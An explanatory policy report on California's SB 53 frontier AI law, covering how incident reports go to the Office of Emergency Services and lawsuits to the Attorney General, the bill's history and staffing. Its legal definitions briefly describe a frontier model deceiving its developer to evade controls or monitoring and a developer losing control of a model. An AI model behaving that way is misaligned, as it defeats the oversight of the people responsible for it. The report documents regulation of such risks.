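# How California's SB 53 Divides Its Work Between the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General

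## What does SB 53 require, and which state offices carry it out?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. It splits the state's work between two offices. Developers report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), and only the Attorney General can sue a developer for penalties.

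Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A year before signing it, he had vetoed SB 1047, a heavier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that none of the newer state bills contains this requirement. SB 53 relies on disclosure instead. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them because companies hold most of the technical expertise. Public bodies then check what the companies claim.

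### Whom the law binds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model that has broad training data and general-purpose output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, or elementary arithmetic steps. The total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a model that starts below the threshold can pass it if a developer continues to train it.

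A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory counts as large if its revenue and its parent company's together exceed that amount. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that first passes $500 million in 2026 does not take on the heavier duties until 2027.

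Only a handful of companies meet both tests. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* puts the number at about five to eight and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted three models above the computing threshold in 2025, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic treats itself as covered by the law. The counts are estimates, because SB 53 does not require companies to register and outsiders often cannot tell how much computing went into a model. Ziosi and colleagues treat which companies the law should cover as a question California still has to settle during implementation.

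### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

Most of the duties depend on the definition of *catastrophic risk*. The law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

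SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss of property.

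A *critical safety incident* is something that has happened, as opposed to something that might. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behavior), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
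- A frontier model deceives its own developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

This is a narrow list. The theft of a leading model's weights falls under the weights provision only if somebody is hurt. Deception of the developer is the only incident that requires no actual harm, but the developer has to judge whether the risk of catastrophe has materially risen. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 uses a slightly wider definition, for its own purposes only, which covers all foundation models and also includes thefts of weights that damage property.

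### The duties

SB 53 places some duties on every frontier developer and adds others for large ones.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it at least once a year |
| New or substantially modified models | Publish a report with basic facts: release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, a way to make contact | Summarize the catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played |
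| In-house use of models | No duty | Send OES a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report them to OES, ordinarily within 15 days | Nothing further |
| Truthfulness | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Make none about compliance with the framework either |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish covered employees, and tell them their rights | Run an anonymous internal channel for their concerns |

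The central document is the *frontier AI framework*, which the statute defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". It must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer will treat a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the precautions that follow, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The developer largely decides for itself what to do about each subject. A September 2025 analysis for a California State Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. However, a large developer must follow its framework once it is published.

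This gives companies a reason to consider which promises they put in the framework. Anthropic keeps two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published for SB 53 and similar laws, covers cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains what Anthropic calls a "voluntary safety policy" and may go further than the law requires. If the two are treated as separate, a promise made only in the voluntary policy is not part of the framework that SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow.

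A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but SB 53 does not require it to list what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tested how much a reader would learn from such explanations. It followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' safety frameworks and compared each change with the developer's own account of the revision. For 64% of the material changes, the account did not convey what had changed and in which direction, and for 30% it did not mention the change even in general terms. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Some of the revisions predate 2026, so these figures describe the industry's habits more than its compliance with SB 53. A language model also did the first round of coding, and no second human coder worked independently. Zhu's examples include Anthropic's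 framework for complying with SB 53, which has a changelog for four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

The report on each new model is due when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to third parties to use, modify or combine with other software. Companies often publish a long technical document at that point, and they can include the required information in it. They may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Outside evaluation is optional. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement to hire a third-party evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. Large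 developers must still disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

A company does not have to file such a report for a model it keeps for its own researchers, because it has not deployed the model. For those models, the state depends on the confidential *internal-use summary*. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 53 does not specify what information the summaries should contain. The paper proposes including facts about the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, such as how long a model works without a human steering it, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tested if the model can fool its monitors. Companies might object that such details would help competitors, but the paper answers that the sensitive parts can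 go privately to regulators. SB 53 already provides a private channel, but it does not require developers to include these facts in what they send.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are *covered employees*, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. OES is not on that list, although California's general whistleblower law still applies. The two offices are therefore likely to learn different things, since OES hears mainly from companies and the Attorney General hears from their employees.

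### The state offices

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes OES as California's public safety and emergency management agency. OES ordinarily prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes and coordinates the response to them, rather than regulating technology. Its unit for digital threats, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, handles OES's work under SB 53. The center's page on the law, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal that accepts incident reports from developers and the public, as well as the internal-use summaries.

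| State office | Part under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and internal-use summaries; reviews developers' incident reports; may pass incident reports to other authorities; publishes anonymized annual figures on incidents from 2027; may accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of California's |
| Attorney General | Alone may sue for civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers; receives whistleblowers' disclosures; may pass reports on; produces a separate annual report on those disclosures |
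| Department of Technology | Recommends each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer |
| Legislature | Receives the annual reports and the Department's recommendations; may receive individual reports; can change the law |
| Governor | Receives the annual reports from OES and the Attorney General; may receive individual reports |

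The Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions so that they keep covering the right companies, since a fixed number such as 10^26 operations quickly becomes outdated. The California Legislature told the Department to look for definitions that are simple to apply, that a company can check before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. The Department cannot change a definition itself, because that takes a new statute.

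SB 53 does not let any of these offices set safety standards or stop a company from releasing a model. Newsom now wants to change that. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November 18 press release from the Governor of California, presents recommendations that the state write baseline standards for AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development, widen incident reporting, and gain the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the recommendations with four outside experts and consulted OES. They are not law, so the division of labor in the table still applies.

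### Preemption

Federal law preempts, or overrides, state law when Congress has validly barred states from legislating on a subject or when a state law conflicts with a federal one. SB 53 similarly overrides rules that California's cities and counties have adopted since January 1, 2025 that specifically address how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

President Donald Trump's administration wants Congress to preempt state AI laws. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and White House recommendations from March 2026 called for a light national framework that would displace existing and future state laws. Neither repealed SB 53. Several 2026 bills would go further by giving federal bodies oversight of frontier developers. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center thinks California, New York and Illinois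 may well shape national policy despite federal resistance, partly because many frontier companies are likely to comply with the strictest common standard.

That prediction is about what companies will do, and even if it is correct, California's offices could still lose their powers under SB 53. If Congress preempted the reporting duty, developers would no longer have to send incident reports to OES. If it preempted the penalties, the Attorney General could no longer sue for them under SB 53. The statute does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", and its remaining provisions survive if a court strikes one down, so a federal law could end one office's role and leave the other's in place.

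## Why do reports go to one office and penalties to another?

Every version of California's frontier AI bills since early 2024 assigned lawsuits against developers to the Attorney General, but the office that would receive incident reports changed twice. Legislators settled on OES in September 2025, a week before the Assembly passed SB 53. In their analyses that month, legislative staff described the change but gave no reason for it. They did explain a related change, writing that legislators removed the Attorney General's proposed power to redefine which companies the law covers because the bill's opponents objected to it.

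| Version | Receives incident reports | Can change which models or developers the law covers | Sues for penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first half of 2024 | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 (a June proposal) | Attorney General |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Attorney General | Government Operations Agency, with a new board's approval | Attorney General |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
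| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | OES | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Attorney General |

### SB 1047 and its board

California first planned to split the work in 2024. Under an early draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), which was later vetoed, developers would have reported each AI safety incident to a new Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology, and the Attorney General would have recovered the penalties. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis, the Division would also have reviewed developers' annual certification reports, issued guidance and standards, and advised the Attorney General on potential violations. That advice would have regularly linked the office that held the reports to the office that could sue, but SB 53 doesn't require OES to advise the Attorney General in this way.

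In June 2024, amendments put the Division under a Board of Frontier Models and let the Division update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis. The bill that both houses passed in late August had no Division and required developers to send incident reports to the Attorney General. Developers had to report within 72 hours of learning of an incident or reasonably believing that one had occurred, according to Inside Global Tech, a technology law blog.

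The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have given the Attorney General much more than incident reports. Developers would have had to submit redacted safety protocols and statements of compliance and, on request, show the Attorney General the full protocol and an outside auditor's full report. The same office could then have sued based on what it read.

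The office receiving reports under SB 1047 would probably have received many. The bill defined a safety incident as anything that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways, including the theft or escape of a model's weights and a model acting on its own without a user's request. An incident could count even if nobody was hurt, whereas three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require actual harm.

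Under the bill, the Government Operations Agency would have written regulations to update the definition of a covered model by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The regulations could not have taken effect until the Board of Frontier Models approved them. Legislative staff later described the board itself as issuing guidance and adopting regulations, but the bill assigned the drafting to the agency.

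Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the parts of his veto message that the Assembly committee later quoted, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and was not based on evidence about what AI systems can do. None of these objections concerns which office would have received the reports.

### What the California Report advised

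After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published its final report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, on June 17, 2025. The report didn't endorse any particular bill, but Wiener drew on it heavily for SB 53.

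The group recommended a system of "adverse event reporting" that would require developers to report incidents and allow users to do so. It argued that combining mandatory and voluntary reports would gather the most evidence. It noted that governments in other fields learn of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses by monitoring products after release. Pooling such reports would narrow the gap between what companies and the government know, and help regulators and companies coordinate their responses. The group also called the system a first step toward measuring the costs and benefits of regulation.

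The group was more cautious about publication. It wrote that general information about a model's risks can be public, but that specific vulnerabilities should be disclosed carefully, with advance notice to those who can fix them.

The Assembly committee quoted these passages at length when it considered SB 53. The passages cover who should report and what the state would gain, but they do not name an office to receive the reports. The group listed better evidence and better coordination as the benefits, and an office can provide both without the power to sue. The advice therefore fits both the July version of SB 53, which gave the reports to the Attorney General, and the September version, which gave them to OES.

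SB 53 follows the advice on who reports, but its narrow list of incidents leaves out most near misses.

### July 2025: the Attorney General does everything

Until July 2025, SB 53 was a smaller bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. On July 9, Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced new duties for the largest AI companies, including reporting the most serious incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. Wiener called the bill "a work in progress".

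The July version gave the Attorney General nearly all of the state's work. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, the Attorney General would have set up the reporting system, reviewed every report from a developer, and brought any lawsuit. The Attorney General could also have adopted regulations each year to update the definition of "large developer", the bill's term at the time for the companies it covered.

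When using that rulemaking power, the Attorney General had to consider federal and international standards and consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. Any new definition also had to be simple and verifiable, criteria that now guide the Department of Technology's recommendations. The Attorney General could not extend the law to developers that were poorly funded or well behind the frontier. If such companies seemed likely to create a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to take a proposal to the Legislature.

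Wiener agreed at the hearing stage to amendments that would have given the office more work. From 2030, independent auditors would have sent it summaries of their findings. Developers would have had to tell it when a model first crossed one of their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The office would also have published annual anonymized figures on incidents, whistleblowers' reports and audits.

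The committee had doubts about the Attorney General's role. New York's legislature had just passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Comparing this with California's 15 days, committee staff asked whether an effective response depended on prompt reporting, and whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. They responded by adding a second route for emergencies, which would require a developer that discovered an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell law enforcement or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Ordinary reports would still go to the Attorney General.

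Staff also worried that if only the Attorney General saw the reports, officials who could act on a risk might never hear of it. They proposed letting the Attorney General share reports with the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The committee thus addressed its concerns about speed and access without moving the reporting system.

### September 2025: reports move to OES

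The September 5 amendments gave the reporting system to OES. They also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which companies the law covers, and instead had the Department of Technology make annual recommendations to the Legislature. The Attorney General remained responsible for bringing lawsuits and receiving whistleblowers' disclosures.

OES received fewer kinds of report than the Attorney General would have under the July version. That version counted any unauthorized access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurt anyone. It also counted a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, even without evidence of a greater catastrophic risk. The September amendments narrowed both categories and dropped the duty to report newly crossed capability thresholds. They also removed the audits, so there would be no auditors' summaries to send.

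OES gained one source of information as the bill changed. The July version would have required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used in-house. The September version made these assessments confidential and required developers to send only summaries to OES.

The changes came late in the legislative session. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a revised analysis for a September 11 hearing, staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly voted 45 to 7 for the bill the next day. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), also from September, correctly named OES in its summary of the bill but still included a statement from Wiener's office that described incident reports going to the Attorney General.

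### Why OES?

The revised Assembly analysis lists changes that legislators made to "address opposition concerns". These include removing the Attorney General's rulemaking power, and keeping assessments of in-house models out of public view while sending summaries to OES. The transfer of incident reports to OES is not on the list. The analysis mentions it separately, as a way to carry out the California Report's advice on adverse event reporting, but in July the same committee had described a system run by the Attorney General in much the same way.

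In July, a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce attacked the rulemaking power, arguing that the Legislature should keep its authority over major policy decisions. It objected to letting bodies without expertise in the subject redefine the law's scope, and it opposed giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide whom the law covered. The coalition suggested that annual review by a legislative committee might keep the definition more current, but did not recommend it. The final law gave the coalition much of what it wanted on this point.

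The Chamber's complaints about incident reporting were different. It wanted more time for investigations, clearer definitions, and protection for developers whose models other companies had modified. The transfer to OES did not satisfy it either. In September the Chamber and two technology trade groups called the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries unnecessary and warned that OES would need strong safeguards against criminals and foreign adversaries. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying. That fits the smaller penalties, the missing audits and the lost rulemaking power, but it does not by itself explain why an emergency agency receives the incident reports.

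Neither Wiener, the bill's author, nor the Governor explains why reports go to one office and penalties to another. Wiener's statement in the September Assembly analysis lists reporting to OES among the bill's features without giving a reason for the choice. The signing announcement, Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents the law as a set of guardrails that build public trust while supporting innovation, an aim that would fit either office. Any account of the motive is therefore an inference.

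Judging by the bill analyses, the most plausible explanation is that OES already had a suitable unit, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. In summarizing existing law, Office of Senate Floor Analyses staff described the center as the hub of the state government's cybersecurity work and said it coordinates information sharing. Receiving confidential reports about dangerous AI incidents is closer to that role than to the role of the Attorney General's Consumer Protection Section, which expected to handle the reports under the earlier version of the bill. This would also explain why OES receives the internal-use summaries, which need secure handling but may never lead to a lawsuit.

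Cost may have contributed to the split. The Attorney General heads California's Department of Justice, which estimated that the earlier version would cost it about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. The estimate covered outside consultants and eight staff, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists. The department told legislators that it would need extra funding to carry out the bill.

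However, the transfer probably did not save the state much. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis, estimated that OES would face ongoing costs of possibly the low millions of dollars a year, plus potentially significant one-time costs for technology and setup. The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands of dollars more each year for its recommendations. The Department of Justice would still have to pay for any lawsuits, which would cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hired staff for them. If cost influenced the decision, it was more likely because the transfer relieved the Department of Justice of a job it had said it could not afford.

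Speed is a weaker explanation, although it seems a natural one for an emergency agency. In July, committee staff wrote that the Attorney General might not be able to respond to an imminent threat in the ways law enforcement could. In September, they wrote almost the same sentence about OES. The deadline for ordinary reports also stayed at 15 days, which would be odd if legislators had moved the reports mainly for a faster response.

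Another possible motive is that a company may be more candid with an office that cannot sue it. None of the committee or floor analyses gives this as a reason for the change.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act also gives incident reports to one office and lawsuits to another. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. That office can also make rules under the act, while the state's attorney general sues for penalties.

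California and New York moved in opposite directions on rulemaking. In July 2025, California's bill let the Attorney General update the bill's central definition by regulation, and the Assembly committee noted that New York's bill had no similar flexibility. California later removed that power from its bill. New York's final law grants rulemaking authority, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state laws with a 2026 federal proposal. New York did lower its maximum penalties. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency requirements and $30 million for later ones, while the final law allows up to $3 million for a later violation.

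New York's office can issue regulations to settle details that the state's law leaves open, but California gave neither OES nor the Department of Technology the power to change which companies SB 53 covers.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law has the same 72-hour deadline and $3 million maximum for later violations as New York's. It also requires large developers to undergo the kind of independent audit that California's legislators dropped. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that no other US jurisdiction requires such audits, and describes the three states' laws as an apparently coordinated set.

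The states' coordination is easier to see in what they require of companies than in how they run their laws. California, New York and Illinois all require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports from roughly the same companies. But the Future of Privacy Forum comparison does not identify which Illinois offices receive incident reports, make any rules or bring lawsuits, so it does not show whether Illinois divides the work as California and New York do.

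New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep up-to-date filings with state agencies about their ownership and business, so officials there should have a list of the companies that consider themselves covered. California has no such requirement. If OES receives no report from a company, it may not know whether the company had no incidents, failed to report one, or believes that SB 53 does not apply to it.

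## What happens to a report sent to the Office of Emergency Services?

The Office of Emergency Services (OES) must review every critical safety incident report that a frontier developer files under SB 53. It does not have to reply, investigate or reach a finding. The law gives it no express power to demand more information, so what it learns about an incident depends mainly on what the developer chooses to write.

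OES also receives incident reports from the public, and internal-use summaries from large developers. SB 53 sets different rules for each.

| | Developer's incident report | Incident report from the public | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends it | Any frontier developer | Anyone | Large frontier developers |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | None | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
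| Must OES review it? | Yes | No | No express duty |
| Open to public records requests? | No | No | No |
| Included in OES's annual figures? | Yes | Only if OES reviews it | No |

### The 15-day report

The deadline runs from the day a frontier developer discovers a critical safety incident involving one of its own frontier models. The California Legislature required OES to set up a reporting mechanism that collects four items:

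- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it involved the internal use of a frontier model

The list does not include the model's name, the number of people hurt, the cause, whether the danger is over, or what the developer has done about it. A developer could include these facts in its statement, and OES could ask for them on its form. But a report with only the four listed items would appear to satisfy the statute.

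SB 53 does not define discovery. A company might learn of an event on one day and conclude a week later that it meets the legal definition. The difference matters most when a model deceives its developer, because the deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer may need time to determine whether it does. Under the vetoed SB 1047, the 72-hour reporting period would have begun as soon as a developer reasonably believed that an incident had occurred. SB 53 has no such wording, so a slow developer has more room to argue that it had not yet discovered anything reportable.

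A developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report but does not have to, so OES may receive only a first account, written while the company was still investigating. The law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk does not clearly require an update, since it excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Some incidents reach OES only if someone reports them voluntarily. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful foundation models. A company harmed by another developer's model also has no duty to report, although it can presumably use the public channel.

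### When somebody is in imminent danger

A shorter deadline applies when a developer finds that a critical safety incident is putting even one person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must then disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction.

If a developer learns on March 1 that it has lost control of a model and that someone has been hurt as a result, it must report this to OES by March 16. If it discovers at noon on March 4 that the model is about to endanger someone's life, it must alert an appropriate authority by noon on March 5.

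SB 53 does not name the authority that must receive the 24-hour disclosure, though Brookings describes it as going to OES. OES may be the right recipient for some incidents, and a local police department or the FBI for others. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis, describes the developer as reporting to the appropriate law enforcement authority. The developer has to choose the recipient during an emergency, and OES's web page on the law does not mention the 24-hour rule.

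The statute is less clear about whether the developer must also send OES the ordinary report within 15 days, because it makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that developers must report within 15 days "unless" the incident poses an imminent risk. This wording suggests that the emergency disclosure replaces the ordinary report.

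The developer probably owes both the emergency disclosure and the 15-day report to OES. The 15-day duty covers "any" critical safety incident, and a developer can easily comply with both rules. The words "subject to" still have an effect on this reading, since they make the shorter deadline apply when OES is itself the appropriate authority. If the emergency disclosure replaced the report, OES might never hear of the most dangerous incidents and would leave them out of its annual figures. That would fit poorly with the Legislature's finding that timely reporting to the government is essential, and with its instruction to interpret the act liberally. A cautious developer will send both, because failing to file a required report can lead to a penalty.

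The emergency rule also covers less than it seems to, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. Unless a model deceives its developer in the way the law describes, an event counts as a critical safety incident only after it has caused harm. Without such deception, a developer that loses control of a model before anyone is hurt has no duty under SB 53 to warn an authority, even if it expects an injury within hours. Other laws might still require a warning.

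### The portal and the center that runs it

Developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially through a portal on the Cal OES page about the law. Most of the page repeats the Legislature's findings or quotes the rule on summaries. It does not list the four items a report must include, define a critical safety incident or explain what Cal OES does with a submission. It also gives developers no guidance on when discovery occurs or how much detail to provide, and refers readers to the bill for more information.

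The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the OES unit that handles this work, has more experience with computer intrusions than with AI. According to Cal OES's brochure *The California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, an executive order created the center in 2015, and it gained full statutory authority in 2018. It shares information about cyber threats with state agencies, utilities and others, and helps law enforcement investigate crimes involving computers. State law, as reproduced by FindLaw, also requires it to run a Cyber Incident Response Team, which leads efforts to detect and respond to cyber threats across California.

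That background prepares the center to handle the theft of a model's weights or a cyberattack by a model. It helps less in judging whether a model deceived its developer or gave someone expert-level help in making a biological weapon. For those incidents, the center would need AI specialists and advice from other agencies.

### Which reports OES has to read

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services (OES) to review incident reports from developers but only allows it to review reports from the public. The law does not define a review or set a deadline for one. OES could satisfy the law's wording by reading a report and filing it, although it may also pass the report to other officials.

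There are practical reasons to treat the public's reports differently. Anyone can file one, so OES may receive complaints about ordinary chatbot errors or about models the law does not cover. Members of the public would also struggle to supply some of the four items, since they rarely know whether an incident involved a company's internal use of a model.

A user, victim or independent researcher may be the only person to report an incident that a developer missed or concealed. If OES does not read such a report, it loses one of its few ways to notice that a developer has failed to report.

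The Office of Emergency Services has to decide which reports need attention first. Ziosi and colleagues list this triage among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also write that the state will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The required contents of a report give OES little basis for sorting reports. The developer's explanation of why an incident qualifies should show which of the four kinds it is, and the item on internal use may show whether outsiders can use the model. Neither shows whether people are still in danger, which an emergency agency would want to know first. OES could fix much of this by adding a few questions to its form, such as whether the incident is continuing and which other authorities the developer has told.

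The most urgent reports may also differ from those most useful as evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy. An incident that is already over may need no response but still reveal a weakness that several companies' models share. If OES ranked reports only by urgency, it could overlook such incidents.

### Internal-use summaries

Large frontier developers send OES an internal-use summary every three months by default. A developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing OES in writing. SB 53 does not require OES to approve the change and sets no maximum interval. A developer might argue that yearly summaries are reasonable because its safety framework is reviewed annually, but it could start using several new models in-house between reports.

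SB 53 requires developers to send OES summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but it does not set a schedule for those assessments. How much OES receives therefore depends partly on how often each developer has promised, in its safety framework, to assess its models.

SB 53 requires OES to review incident reports from developers, but not the summaries. The law's provision on sharing reports with other officials doesn't mention the summaries either. OES presumably reads them, but a summary could describe a worrying trend without triggering any legally required step.

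OES must protect the summaries from unauthorized access and take "all necessary precautions" to limit them to staff with a specific need to know the information. These requirements partly address trade groups' 2025 warnings about criminals and foreign adversaries.

The restriction applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", so it may also cover incident reports about in-house models. If so, OES could use the fourth item in an incident report to identify which reports to restrict. But at least some OES staff would need access to both kinds of document to notice when an incident matched a risk the same developer had described months earlier.

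### Why the public cannot request the reports

The California Public Records Act lets people request records from state agencies. SB 53 exempts two kinds of records from the act: incident reports submitted to OES by developers or the public, and reports on internal-use assessments.

California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify a law that limits access to public records. The Legislature said that releasing details from these documents could endanger people or interfere with incident response. This reason is stronger for some reports than for others. A description of an unfixed security flaw could help an attacker, while knowing only that a company reported an incident two years ago probably would not. The exemption covers both kinds of information and has no end date.

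The exemption removes a duty to release the reports, but it does not itself forbid OES from publishing information from them, and developers can still publish their own. It also refers to reports submitted to OES, so if a developer makes a 24-hour disclosure to a police department, the police would have to rely on some other exemption, such as the one for investigative files, to keep it private.

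### Staff and money

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explainer, says the law suddenly makes OES an important governing body for frontier AI. The Governor's 2026–27 budget proposal included two positions and $618,000 a year for that role, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The proposal would have given OES 1,914 positions and $3 billion in total, with most of the money going to grants and disaster funding.

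The proposed funding was for setting up the two reporting channels. California's fiscal year starts on July 1, so the funding would have begun six months after developers had to start reporting. OES presumably used existing staff and money until then.

Legislators had little reliable information about OES's costs when they passed SB 53. The *Senate Third Reading* analysis described the version that gave the reports to OES, but its cost estimates still assumed that the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, would receive and review them, and it gave no figure for OES. Another Assembly floor analysis said OES's continuing costs could be in the low millions of dollars a year, well above what the Governor later requested. Budget committee staff wrote that the fiscal estimates left out OES because the amendments came so late.

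Even after OES took over the reporting system, the Governor's budget proposed eight positions for the Department of Justice, with $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year afterward. The department had expected to need about the same when it was going to run the system itself. Moving the reports to OES therefore seems to have saved the department little or nothing, which makes cost a weaker reason for the move. The agenda does not explain what the eight staff would do.

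The proposal would give the Attorney General's office, which can sue, four times as many new positions as the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. Committee staff recommended postponing a decision on both requests, so these figures are not final.

Two people may be enough to handle the reports in an ordinary year. If the five to eight companies that Brookings counts as large developers each send a summary every three months, OES will receive 20 to 32 summaries a year. Incident reports from developers should be rare, because most kinds require actual harm. But a serious incident, or a large number of reports from the public, could quickly overwhelm a two-person team unless it borrowed staff from elsewhere in OES.

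Just before the law took effect, OES was looking for someone to lead the center. Cal OES's *Cybersecurity Integration Center Commander* (2025), a job advertisement posted on November 26, offered a salary of about $160,000 to $178,000 for the post, which the Governor would fill. It asked for a deep understanding of cybersecurity operations, threat analysis and emergency management, but did not mention AI. OES has since hired at least one person who has worked on frontier AI policy. Michael Chen, who helped write the report by Ziosi and colleagues while at the University of Oxford, now works there.

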